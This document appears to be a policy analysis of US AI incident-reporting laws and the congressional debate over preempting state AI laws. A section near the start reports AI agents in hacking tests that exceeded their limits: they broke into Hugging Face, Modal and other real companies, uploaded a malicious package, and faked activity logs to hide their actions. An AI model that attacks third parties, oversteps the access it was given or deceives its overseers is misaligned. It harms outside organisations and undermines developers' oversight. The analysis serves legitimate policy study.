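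- **June 26 and 27:** Agents taking a hacking test gained administrator rights over the server. A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- **July 5:** After the server failed, staff discovered the administrator-level break-in and took the server offline.
- **July 7 and 8:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.
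- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- **July 19 to 21:** OpenAI detected suspicious activity, connected it to the breach, informed Hugging Face and made a public disclosure.

The agents were trying to get the answers to ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI had given them. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents found the improvised message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also entered a customer's environment at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and an account on another service.

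Three of the four incident categories clearly don't apply. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control cover only incidents in which someone was hurt, and nobody was. The financial damage was far below the third category's $1 billion threshold. The remaining category, deception, has several elements.

In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, because public accounts didn't cover whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research nonprofit METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is good evidence of deception.

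The evaluation exclusion probably doesn't cover OpenAI's test. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself, although KQED reported that it expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running. ExploitGym measures hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that OpenAI had designed the test to produce an attack on a real company.

The hardest element to satisfy is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk." Arnold and Llerena note that most improvements in AI add to the possible consequences of an agent's actions, and that this breach was far from causing mass injury. But a state lawyer could quote OpenAI (2026), which called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said it implied that models' theoretical hacking abilities apply in real-world settings.

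Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a California Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold." METR's finding about the logs came out later that month, so Snow didn't have the best public evidence of deception. Cal OES has also told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company spoke to law enforcement and other government authorities, but that doesn't establish that it filed a report under SB 53.

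A broader definition might have led to a warning before the attack. By July 5, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal server. If that had counted as a reportable loss of control, a 72-hour deadline would have passed on July 8, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have passed on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

A report wouldn't have stopped the tests, since Cal OES has no power to suspend them. But officials could have asked why OpenAI was resuming them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet see the significance of the message board. Having to write a report might have made them look more closely.

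### Three intrusions that Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests, had left the connection open.

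Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target. It took credentials, gained access to several hundred rows of data, and continued after recognizing the system was real. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of code. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded the target was real.

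These cases fall outside SB 53 more clearly than the Hugging Face attack does. Anthropic reported no injuries and no damage approaching $1 billion. The models attacked third parties but did not deceive Anthropic, and they had no network barrier to get around because the connection was open. Even the July House bill, which counts loss of control without an injury, might not cover these cases, because Anthropic maintains that the models were doing what the test asked and that none deliberately tried to escape.

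Anthropic identified all three cases on July 24, contacted the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. Anthropic doesn't mention in the account notifying any state or federal agency. The two organizations it had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, so the public might never have heard of them without Anthropic's review and voluntary disclosure.

Before its 2026 amendments, New York's RAISE Act had wording that might have covered both companies' cases. Its list of safety incidents included a critical failure of technical controls, according to National Law Review, and a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. A company could still have argued that an event didn't show an increased risk of critical harm, but it couldn't have avoided reporting just because nobody was injured.

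OpenAI has proposed its own addition to California's law, which would cover models in training or testing whose conduct "could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise the third party's confidential information," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This wording fits the Hugging Face attack and at least two of Anthropic's cases. It might miss the break-in that OpenAI discovered on July 5, because OpenAI itself ran the server involved.

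### An attack that injures 40 people and costs $600 million

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to attack several hospitals' computers. The resulting equipment failures seriously injure 40 people, and the attack causes $600 million in property damage. It falls 11 people short of SB 53's casualty threshold for a catastrophe and just over $400 million short of its property damage threshold, and the law doesn't combine injuries and property damage to reach a threshold.

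Other losses might not count toward the $1 billion. If the hospital companies' shares also lost $700 million in value, the total under SB 53 would still be $600 million. Income lost from canceled operations might not count as damage to property either.

Whether the developer must report depends heavily on how the attack happened:

| How the attack happened | 40 injured | 60 injured |
|---|---|---|
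| Criminals direct a publicly released model throughout | No report | No report |
| Criminals start the model and leave it unsupervised | No report | Report |
| The model escapes its developer's control | Report | Report |
| Criminals run a model from stolen weights | Report | Report |

Stolen weights and loss of control have no minimum number of victims, so a single injury is enough. But if criminals direct a released model throughout a cyberattack, the developer wouldn't have to report it even if it injured 500 people, because the definition covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The definition covers expert help to human attackers only for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The July House bill adds cyber weapons to that list, which could change the answer in the first row for 60 injuries, but not for 40.

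An attorney general might argue that a catastrophic risk had "materialized" because the attack, which injured 40 people, could easily have injured hundreds. Arnold and Llerena read the category as requiring the full amount of harm, and a company would surely read it the same way. The 24-hour emergency deadline wouldn't help, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

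An attack on this scale could plausibly prompt Congress to pass a law. If that law copied the state definition and the same criminals repeated the attack a year later, the developer might still not have to report it.

### A theft of weights that harms nobody

In another case, thieves copy a frontier model's weights on March 1 and the developer notices on March 10. None of the three laws requires the developer to report the theft, because nobody is hurt.

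If people steal a model, the theft does not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even if the model cost $2 billion to develop. The law counts intangible property, but a catastrophic risk has to arise from something the model does.

If someone then used the stolen model to injure a patient on June 1, and the developer learned of the injury that day, California would require a report by June 16, 107 days after the theft. New York and Illinois would require one by June 4, 95 days after the theft. The thieves could have distributed copies in the meantime. Under the July House bill, the report would have been due on March 13.

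California does protect some employees who report a danger earlier. A member of the company's risk staff could tell the attorney general about the theft in March if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public. The whistleblower chapter's broader definition of an incident, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), helps determine which employees are protected, but it doesn't require the company to report anything. California would therefore be relying on an employee to volunteer information that the company could lawfully withhold.

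### Likely triggers that the state laws leave out

Some events that could prompt Congress to act fall largely outside these definitions. If a teenager died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, the death would involve none of the listed weapons or attacks. Many such deaths, following separate conversations, wouldn't count as a single incident. A lawyer could argue that a loss of control caused one of these deaths, but that would be difficult to support if the chatbot was answering the user in the ordinary way.

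Most fraud is outside the definition too. SB 53 covers theft by false pretense only when a model commits it without meaningful supervision and a single incident causes more than $1 billion in losses. If scammers used cloned voices to take $20,000 from each of 10,000 people, the losses would total $200 million, a fifth of that threshold.

The state definitions exempt smaller models, however much damage they do. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that it might need to pass another law. The act only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. The Next Web reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI expects "ongoing, persistent" attacks from AI systems, with the threat coming from open-source models only months behind the leading ones.

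Open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, are a difficult case even when they exceed the computing threshold. Downloading the weights isn't unauthorized access, and a developer may never learn what someone did with a copy on a private computer.

The laws also don't cover mistakes by businesses that only use a frontier model. If a hospital carelessly connected a model to its drug-ordering system and 12 patients received the wrong doses, the hospital would not have to report it. The developer would have to report the mistake only if it amounted to a loss of control.

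### Would incident reports still help Congress?

Defenders of the template argue that Congress will lack basic facts after any AI disaster and that incident reporting can supply them. When SB 53 passed, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explained that governments need to hear about incidents so they can intervene before a catastrophe. Reports can also settle arguments, since members who disagree about whether agents often escape from tests could check how many escapes companies had reported.

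At present they would have to rely on outsiders and volunteers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The number of cases that companies have not disclosed is unknown.

Critics reply that Congress would be passing a text written for a different problem. SB 53's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts," but the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's intrusions happened during testing. The law's supporters also described it as broader than its final text. A California State Senate press release listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents to report, without mentioning that anyone had to be injured.

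Some critics want audits more than better reports. ARI objected in 2025 that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Wiener believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the bill's audits could have helped. An auditor might well have questioned Anthropic's test network, though a yearly audit could easily have missed a problem that began in April.

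The critics are right about the enacted definition, but the events of 2026 strengthen the case for incident reporting in general. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organization, could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Congress therefore had a detailed account of how the agents behaved but much less independent evidence about OpenAI's conduct. A federal agency with the power to demand records wouldn't have to accept those limits.

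Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring short reports on a wide range of events and detailed ones on a narrower range. For agents, Congress could require a short report whenever a model enters an outside computer system without permission or defeats a control meant to isolate it, even if no one is hurt. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack, the earlier takeover of OpenAI's server and all three of Anthropic's cases. It would not address chatbot-linked suicides or most fraud, which need separate laws.

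The reports would also have to reach people who can use them. SB 53 expressly lets California share incident reports with the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the quarterly summaries of internal risk, the documents most likely to describe a model like Mythos before its release. The New York State Senate's text lets the state's new office share both, so it is the better one for Congress to copy.

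## How a crisis changes the bargaining over preemption

Congress could correct the state definition of an incident in a few lines, but passing them would be harder because much of the argument in Congress since 2025 has been about whether state AI laws should survive at all. A serious incident would put pressure on both sides.

### Four attempts to override state laws

In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into the Republicans' budget reconciliation package. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions that don't mainly concern federal spending or revenue. The sponsors therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposes preemption, blames the failure partly on this workaround and partly on vague language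 that covered more than Cruz's team publicly claimed.

Fewer senators opposed preemption in principle than the 99 who voted to remove the moratorium. Nearly everyone who had favored the moratorium must have voted to remove it too, presumably because it had already lost. It also offered no federal safety rules in exchange for the state ones, so senators who wanted federal rules had no reason to support it.

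Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws that November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. This time they considered using the annual defense bill, and President Trump publicly called for one federal standard, which he had not done during the summer fight. According to Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas objected. So did Jack Reed, the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, who said states had to lead because Washington had not produced appropriate legislation. According to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Congress passed the defense bill in December without a general override of state AI laws, though it included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess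 and use AI.

Trump's executive order that month created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed White House advisers to recommend a uniform federal framework to Congress, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). Danielle Davis, a technology policy director at the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, told Duball that such a task force would use litigation to create a federal standard that Congress had not passed.

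The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge those laws in court, but the challenges still have to succeed. Trump's order led some states to narrow their legislation. Still, states were increasingly regulating AI six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

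The June 2026 House draft was the first of these attempts to offer substantial federal safety rules in return for preemption. Trahan released it with two other Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a more divided party, with a leading House Democrat undercutting the draft and members split between compromise and sweeping regulation.

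Democrats also had a reason to wait. According to the Miami Herald, one told reporters that the party would have its own framework by the end of the year, ready for when it controlled the House. Republican leaders didn't rush to adopt the draft either. Steve Scalise supported preemption but said he would look to Brett Guthrie, the chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte.

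As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted neither the FRONTIER Act, with its narrower preemption clause, nor the November proposal from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer.

### Who needs a bill

If Congress does nothing, the state laws stay in force, so senators who want companies to follow only federal rules need a bill, while those satisfied with the state laws can wait. Preemption also becomes harder to pass as more states legislate, because each new law gives another governor and attorney general a state law to defend.

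Supporters of preemption would not need Congress if the Justice Department persuaded courts to strike down the state laws, but no federal suit is known, so the threat of litigation gives them little leverage.

Safety advocates often need a federal bill too, because the state laws don't provide for emergency orders or access to classified intelligence. A senator who thinks the state laws are too weak might accept some preemption in exchange for those federal powers.

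A made-up example shows why an incident could push the trade in either direction. Suppose two senators must agree before anything can pass, and each scores the possible outcomes against the situation before the incident:

| Outcome | Senator who wants strong safety rules | Senator who wants preemption |
|---|---|---|
| No bill | 0 | 0 |
| Federal floor | +10 | −3 |
| Strong federal rules, narrow preemption | +6 | +2 |
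| Weak federal rules, broad preemption | −4 | +8 |

Before the incident, a bill with strong rules and narrow preemption is the only one that both senators prefer to no bill. Even that bill could fail if either senator expects a better deal after the next election.

Now suppose an incident lowers the value of doing nothing to −5 for each senator. The senator who wants preemption would accept a federal floor, because −3 is better than −5. The senator who wants safety rules would accept weak rules with broad preemption, because −4 is better than −5. All three bills have become possible, and which one passes would depend on who controls the text, who fears blame more and who can hold out longer.

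The incident might also make people value the state laws more. If the first senator scored a weak federal law another 5 points lower because it displaced those laws, the score would fall to −9, and the senator would prefer no bill. The floor and the narrow trade would still be possible.

After an incident, support for the state laws would probably depend on whether they had helped. The Hugging Face attack is a weak argument for SB 53, because Cal OES said the attack fell below the reporting threshold and California sued under older laws. But if a California incident report had led officials to stop a theft of model weights, members of Congress would find it much harder to vote to end that reporting system.

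### Would an incident buy preemption or block it?

Anthropic's Anthony Cimino and Bullock both see preemption as something Congress could trade for strong federal rules. The Senate negotiators were working on such a trade in September 2026. An incident could make a deal easier by persuading Republicans to accept stronger federal powers and Democrats to accept fewer state powers. Companies would also have more reason to support a deal if they expected a dozen legislatures to respond to the incident separately.

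Some opponents of particular preemption clauses appear open to preemption if the federal law is strong enough. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, said the June draft didn't justify preempting the states but that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts," according to Roll Call. Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak.

A disaster could also make preemption harder to pass. Brad Carson describes state legislators as a backstop, and a backstop would look more valuable after a disaster. Few members of Congress would want to explain to victims' families why they had voted to cancel a state's safety law. Duball reports that Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told a hearing in November 2025 that Congress must let states protect their residents. Neither Carson nor Pallone was forecasting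 how Congress would vote after a disaster, but their arguments would be easier to make then.

Reed's objection is easier to answer because it rests on Washington's failure to legislate, which a strong federal law would remedy. Hawley helped lead the removal of the 2025 moratorium and has since sponsored a federal testing program, so he wants more federal oversight but has not accepted that state laws must be preempted. If enough Republicans agreed with him after an incident, Democrats could get federal rules without giving up much state authority.

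### What the alarm of 2026 accomplished

Trahan says the Mythos announcement won her support for a federal bill, and she then released a draft that contained preemption. That sequence supports the idea that a scare can produce a trade. Days before the draft came out, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call. The timing suggests Mythos may have contributed to the order, but voluntary reviews did not commit him to any new law.

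The alarm grew after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and AI researchers issued public warnings in September. That month, ten House members asked their leaders for an urgent response. They included Jacobs, who wants a federal floor, and Obernolte, who wants a single national standard. In the passages of their letter that Rep. Lori Trahan's office quoted, the members asked for more oversight, security and transparency and said committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills. Those passages don't mention preemption. Members who disagreed about state law could agree that Congress should act quickly, at least while they didn't have to settle that disagreement.

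Republican leaders were less worried. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the issue a "hoax," Roll Call reported on September 15. Several Republican senators said they didn't discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax" but wanted industry to develop its own rules first, some of which Congress could later write into law. By the end of the month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

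In terms of the made-up example, the people who could block a bill did not yet have enough to lose by doing nothing. This is only weak evidence of how they would respond to a worse incident, because nobody was known to have been injured in the 2026 attacks. A Speaker who can tell companies to police themselves after a data breach might not be able to do so after 60 deaths.

The preemption proposed in the House narrowed during the year. Advocacy groups' complaints about the June draft explain this better than alarm over the Hugging Face attack does. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the attack on July 21, and the FRONTIER Act's narrower clause appeared two days later, so the sponsors had almost certainly negotiated it before they knew what had happened. The change is therefore weak evidence that alarm makes it harder to displace state law.

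The Senate talks are evidence for the opposite prediction, since the negotiators kept preemption in their plan in September while considering much stronger federal powers. They never finished a bill, so nobody learned whether 60 senators would have accepted preemption in exchange for those powers.

Trahan's position within the party improved during the same months. Roll Call reported that House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries cited her work in September as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI. Two of the three chairs of Jeffries's AI commission, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, also signed the September letter about urgency. Neither action endorsed the bill's preemption clause, but the discussion had clearly continued after the draft's poor reception in June.

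The June draft continued to hurt the bill after the text changed. In September, Roll Call described the bill as preempting state laws on AI development for three years, as the June draft would have done, although the July text had replaced that clause seven weeks earlier. Sponsors who plan to offer narrow preemption in a crisis would do well to publish the narrow version first.

### What the November elections change

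Democrats will control both chambers from January, so they will decide which bills come to a vote. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote on November 19 that the party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56 seats, Democrats would still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators if every senator voted, and a two-thirds majority in the House.

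Supporters of preemption therefore most need to persuade Trump. They will no longer control committees or the floor, but the president can refuse to sign a bill setting federal minimum standards unless Democrats add preemption. Whether Trump would want such a deal is unclear. In November 2025 he demanded a single federal standard, and in September 2026 he wrote that AI needed no guardrail beyond a strong and smart president. If he wants neither new federal rules nor state laws, he may have to accept one of them, because a veto would leave the state laws in force.

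The elections also remove one reason Democrats had for delay in June, which was to wait until they had a majority. From January, voters could blame them for inaction. Hickenlooper calls the two years before the presidential election an "audition" for the party on AI safety and its other priorities. Some Democrats might still prefer to wait for a new president who would sign a federal floor, but a serious incident would make waiting hard to defend.

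Committee chairs will affect what kind of trade is possible. Cantwell and Pallone are the senior Democrats on the committees that handle most of this subject and would normally become their chairs. Cantwell has stated a condition for preemption, which gives Republicans something to negotiate over. Pallone's 2025 remarks suggest he would be less open to preemption, especially a clause as broad as the one in the June draft.

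The party hasn't chosen its Senate leader. In late November, Giella cited a count of 16 senators for Schumer, six for Van Hollen and about 31 undecided or unclear. Schumer's spokesperson promised comprehensive legislation and said incoming committee chairs had been working on it for months. Van Hollen wants enforceable guardrails first and a long-term framework later, which a joint committee of Congress would help develop. A short bill based on the state texts fits his plan better, because Congress could pass the basic reporting duties without waiting for the rest. As Giella describes them, neither plan settles what would happen to state laws.

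New warnings continue to increase the pressure. According to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026), leading Democrats called for restrictions on November 25 after Axios reported on safety alarms inside AI companies. But the incoming majority doesn't need much more convincing that AI is dangerous, so another warning would change the bargaining more if it persuaded the four or more Republicans whose votes a bill would need.

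### What voters have been asked

*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in the midterm exit polls called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Members of both parties can expect to hear this figure often.

The result is weak evidence of what voters think about frontier safety laws, because it combines two subjects. A voter angry about a data center's electricity use could have chosen that answer without wanting any rule on catastrophic risk, and so could a voter who welcomed the data center's jobs. An answer about how much an issue mattered doesn't show which policy the voter wanted, though Trahan may still be right that voters backed AI guardrails. The result is even weaker evidence on preemption, since a voter could want strict rules and not care which government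 wrote them.

Wording would matter a great deal in a poll on preemption. Consider two possible questions about the same bill:

- "Should Congress stop states from enforcing their own AI safety laws?"
- "Should one national AI safety standard replace different rules in each state?"

The first question mentions only what people would lose, and the second makes the change sound like a minor administrative fix. Many people would probably answer no to the first and yes to the second. A more useful question would describe the federal rules, say which state laws would end, and ask whether the respondent prefers that bill or no bill. If pollsters asked it before and after an incident, members of Congress could see whether the public had become more attached to state laws or more impatient for federal ones.

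### Fast routes through Congress

After an incident, congressional leaders would have several ways to move a bill quickly:

| Route | Votes it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent in the Senate | No senator objects | One opponent can stop it |
| Suspension of the rules in the House | Two-thirds of those voting | Needs many votes from both parties |
| Ordinary Senate bill | 60 to end debate, then a majority | Needs Republican votes from January |
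| Budget reconciliation | A majority in each chamber | Excludes most safety rules |
| Defense or spending bill | Usually 60 in the Senate | Party leaders must agree to include it |

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent in September 2026 for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies would control. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy considered this the only achievable idea in the near term and said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them. Congress hasn't enacted a kill-switch requirement. A single senator who dislikes a bill or wants something in return can block unanimous consent, even when the bill is short.

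Suspension of the rules is less demanding. The House limits debate to 40 minutes and allows no floor amendments, so members vote on the text as its sponsors bring it. If all 435 members voted, a bill would need 290 votes to pass. Members are more likely to accept those terms for definitions they have already seen in three state laws than for a new 269-page bill. But because of the ban on amendments, nobody could add a missing framework topic or define an undefined word during the debate.

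Reconciliation would let Democrats avoid the 60-vote threshold in the Senate, though they would still need the president's signature. A reconciliation bill could probably fund CAISI. A duty to report stolen model weights has little to do with the federal budget, so it would almost certainly break the reconciliation rules, as would a plain preemption clause.

### Adding AI rules to a bill that must pass

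Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than six decades, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. By mid-October 2026, the 2027 bill had passed the House and cleared the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators from both chambers normally write the final version late in the year. Congress could therefore respond to a December incident with a quick amendment, while legislation after a February incident might have to wait ten months for the next defense bill. A government funding deadline could offer an earlier chance.

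Must-pass bills give party leaders unusual influence. In 2025, Reed expected them to consider adding the AI moratorium to the defense bill. Once leaders settle the final text, most members must accept or reject the whole package, so a senator who opposed preemption might have to vote against military pay to stop it.

The same pressure could help supporters of a floor. Trump could easily veto a separate AI safety bill, but it would be much harder for him to veto the entire defense budget over an incident reporting rule. Since Democrats will lead both chambers in 2027, they may come to favor this route more than Republicans did in 2025.

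Congress can also attach AI rules to the renewal of an expiring law. The June draft would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats, through fiscal year 2035. Roll Call reported that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had held up a long-term renewal. Combining the two might win votes from members who want the renewal, but it would also draw the AI rules into an existing dispute over the cybersecurity agency. In a bill meant to pass within weeks, each added provision needs to attract more supporters than opponents.

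### Committees and the choice of agency

Committees can delay a bill without opposing it. Stan reports that Cruz canceled a meeting to vote on AI bills before the August 2026 recess because he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. A month later, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, doubted that an AI proposal would get a vote in the limited time available.

The agency a bill puts in charge helps determine which committees want to examine it. The FRONTIER Act uses the Commerce Department, Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill uses the Energy Department, and a bill by Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Trahan argues that Commerce would work in the open instead of within the national security apparatus. But after a cyberattack, members might prefer an agency that already handles emergencies. Changing the agency in a prepared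 bill could add another committee's review and make the bill's provisions on staff and confidentiality out of date.

Hickenlooper's proposed select committee could bring the Senate's work on AI together in one place. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) describes it as part of a debate among Senate Democrats about how to establish guardrails quickly. But unless the Senate let the committee write legislation, its members would still have to send their ideas to the existing committees. Setting it up during a crisis would probably take more time than it saved.

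Leaders could move faster by writing the bill themselves in private. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, warn against repeating Schumer's closed-door AI meetings of 2023. Their concern is especially relevant to preemption, because a few words can displace dozens of laws. Publishing the final text even two days before a vote would let state attorneys general check which of their states' laws would survive.

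### How a short bill could get past the preemption fight

All these routes favor a short, familiar bill, but a preemption clause can be short too. A single sentence could bar states from regulating AI models, and it would have much larger consequences than several pages copied from SB 53. An equally short savings clause could protect every stricter state law. Narrow preemption takes more drafting, because Congress has to match each state duty it displaces with a federal one.

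Congress could put off the problem by enacting only incident reporting rules, with a savings clause, and leaving the argument about audits and frameworks for later. Supporters of preemption would have reason to object even if they liked the reporting rules, because Democrats who already had the safety rules they most wanted would have less reason to give up state authority in a later deal.

An expiry date could make the postponement more acceptable. If the reporting rules lapsed after two years unless Congress renewed them, supporters of preemption could reopen the bargain then, and Democrats would have federal rules in the meantime without giving up any state law. The two sides might not agree on a renewal, in which case the federal rules would lapse but the state laws would remain.

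## When Congress took up state laws after earlier disasters

Congress has argued over preemption after disasters in other industries. Oil spill bills stalled for 14 years, partly because of disputes over preemption, until the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The law that followed let states keep stricter liability rules. After a series of toy recalls in 2007, Congress adopted most of a California limit on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, and displaced state limits that differed from the federal one. Data breaches have prompted federal bills since 2005, but Congress has never passed a general law requiring companies to tell people when their data is stolen.

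| | Oil spills | Phthalates in toys | Data breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| State template | Liability laws in 24 states, such as Maine's of 1970 | California's limits, signed in October 2007 | California's notification law, in force from July 2003 |
| Shock | *Exxon Valdez* spill, March 1989 | Toy recalls, 2007 | ChoicePoint, 2005; Equifax, 2017 |
| Time from shock to federal law | Almost 17 months | About a year | No general law by December 2026 |
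| Preemption | States keep stricter liability rules | Federal limits displace different state limits | Leading bills would have displaced state laws |
| What changed in translation | Caps on liability, which most of these states lacked | Three of six limits became temporary; the federal law covered more products | Some bills required notice only if a breach created a risk of identity theft |

### Oil spills: the states kept their stricter laws

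Maine's 1970 law charged oil terminals half a cent for each barrel that arrived by sea and used the money for cleanup and compensation. It also made terminal operators liable for spills whether or not they had been careless, according to the Maine Supreme Court's *Portland Pipe Line Corp. v. Environmental Improvement Comm'n* (1973). Many other states wrote their own versions. *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, by Moorman and Stone, counts 24 states with oil spill liability laws, 17 of which set no limit on what a spiller could owe.

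Congress didn't copy any one of these state laws. Its first comprehensive bill came out of a 1975 study by the US Attorney General, and Congress had already created a similar fund for oil from the trans-Alaska pipeline. The oil case is therefore better evidence about preemption than about whether Congress copies state laws.

The House committee's version of that bill would have stopped people from suing under state law for damage the bill covered, and stopped states from charging the industry for funds that duplicated the federal one. The House passed some version of the bill in five Congresses and the Senate passed bills twice, but the two chambers never agreed. *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones 1989) calls preemption the "primary stumbling block." Walter Jones, a North Carolina Democrat, chaired the House committee behind the bills and favored preemption. According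 to Eisner (2014), oil companies, shippers and insurers wanted uniform federal caps on liability, but coastal states with unlimited liability blocked them.

Other obstacles also held up the oil spill legislation. In 1980, the House attached the oil provisions to the hazardous waste law known as Superfund, but negotiators dropped them from the final text. The Reagan administration then opposed the legislation until 1984. Congress had also failed to finish a bill after earlier disasters, including the Ixtoc I well spill off Mexico, which began in 1979 and grew to more than ten times the size of the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

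Jones introduced another bill on March 16, 1989. Eight days later, the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound (Wallenberg 1991, *Great Expectations*). Congress already had a bill to work from, but the spill didn't settle the argument over state law. In June, Jones's committee voted 26 to 16 to preempt state liability laws. The full House reversed that decision on November 8, voting 279 to 143 to let states keep stricter rules.

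The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws* attributes the industry's weaker influence to the spill and to the Bush administration's new emphasis on the environment. The long wait for a floor debate also gave environmental groups, which had lost in the committees, time to lobby for amendments, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Oil Spill Liability / State Pre-Emption* (1989). A faster process might have produced the opposite result. If House leaders had brought up the committee's text in June under suspension of the rules, with no floor amendments, members could have saved the state laws only by voting down the whole bill.

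The White House wanted preemption for a different reason from the industry's. Two international treaties on spill compensation required limits on state liability, and Bush (1989) argued in *Statement of Administration Policy* that the treaties would make American judgments easier to enforce in foreign courts. House and Senate negotiators rejected the treaties in 1990 because the treaties would have overridden stricter federal and state laws, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Conferees Agree on Oil Spill Liability Measure for U.S.* (1990). Both chambers passed the final bill unanimously, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on August 18, less than ten months after his administration had opposed removing preemption. A president's objection to a federal floor may therefore be negotiable, although few AI bills are likely to pass unanimously.

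The Oil Pollution Act raised the federal liability limit for large tankers from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton. The owner of a 50,000-ton tanker could owe up to $60 million for a spill, compared with $7.5 million before. The owner could owe more if the spill resulted from gross negligence or a violation of federal safety rules. A state with unlimited liability could still pursue the owner for the rest of the damage. Under section 1018, codified in Title 33 of the U.S. Code, nothing in the act preempts a state's power to impose "additional liability or requirements" concerning oil spills.

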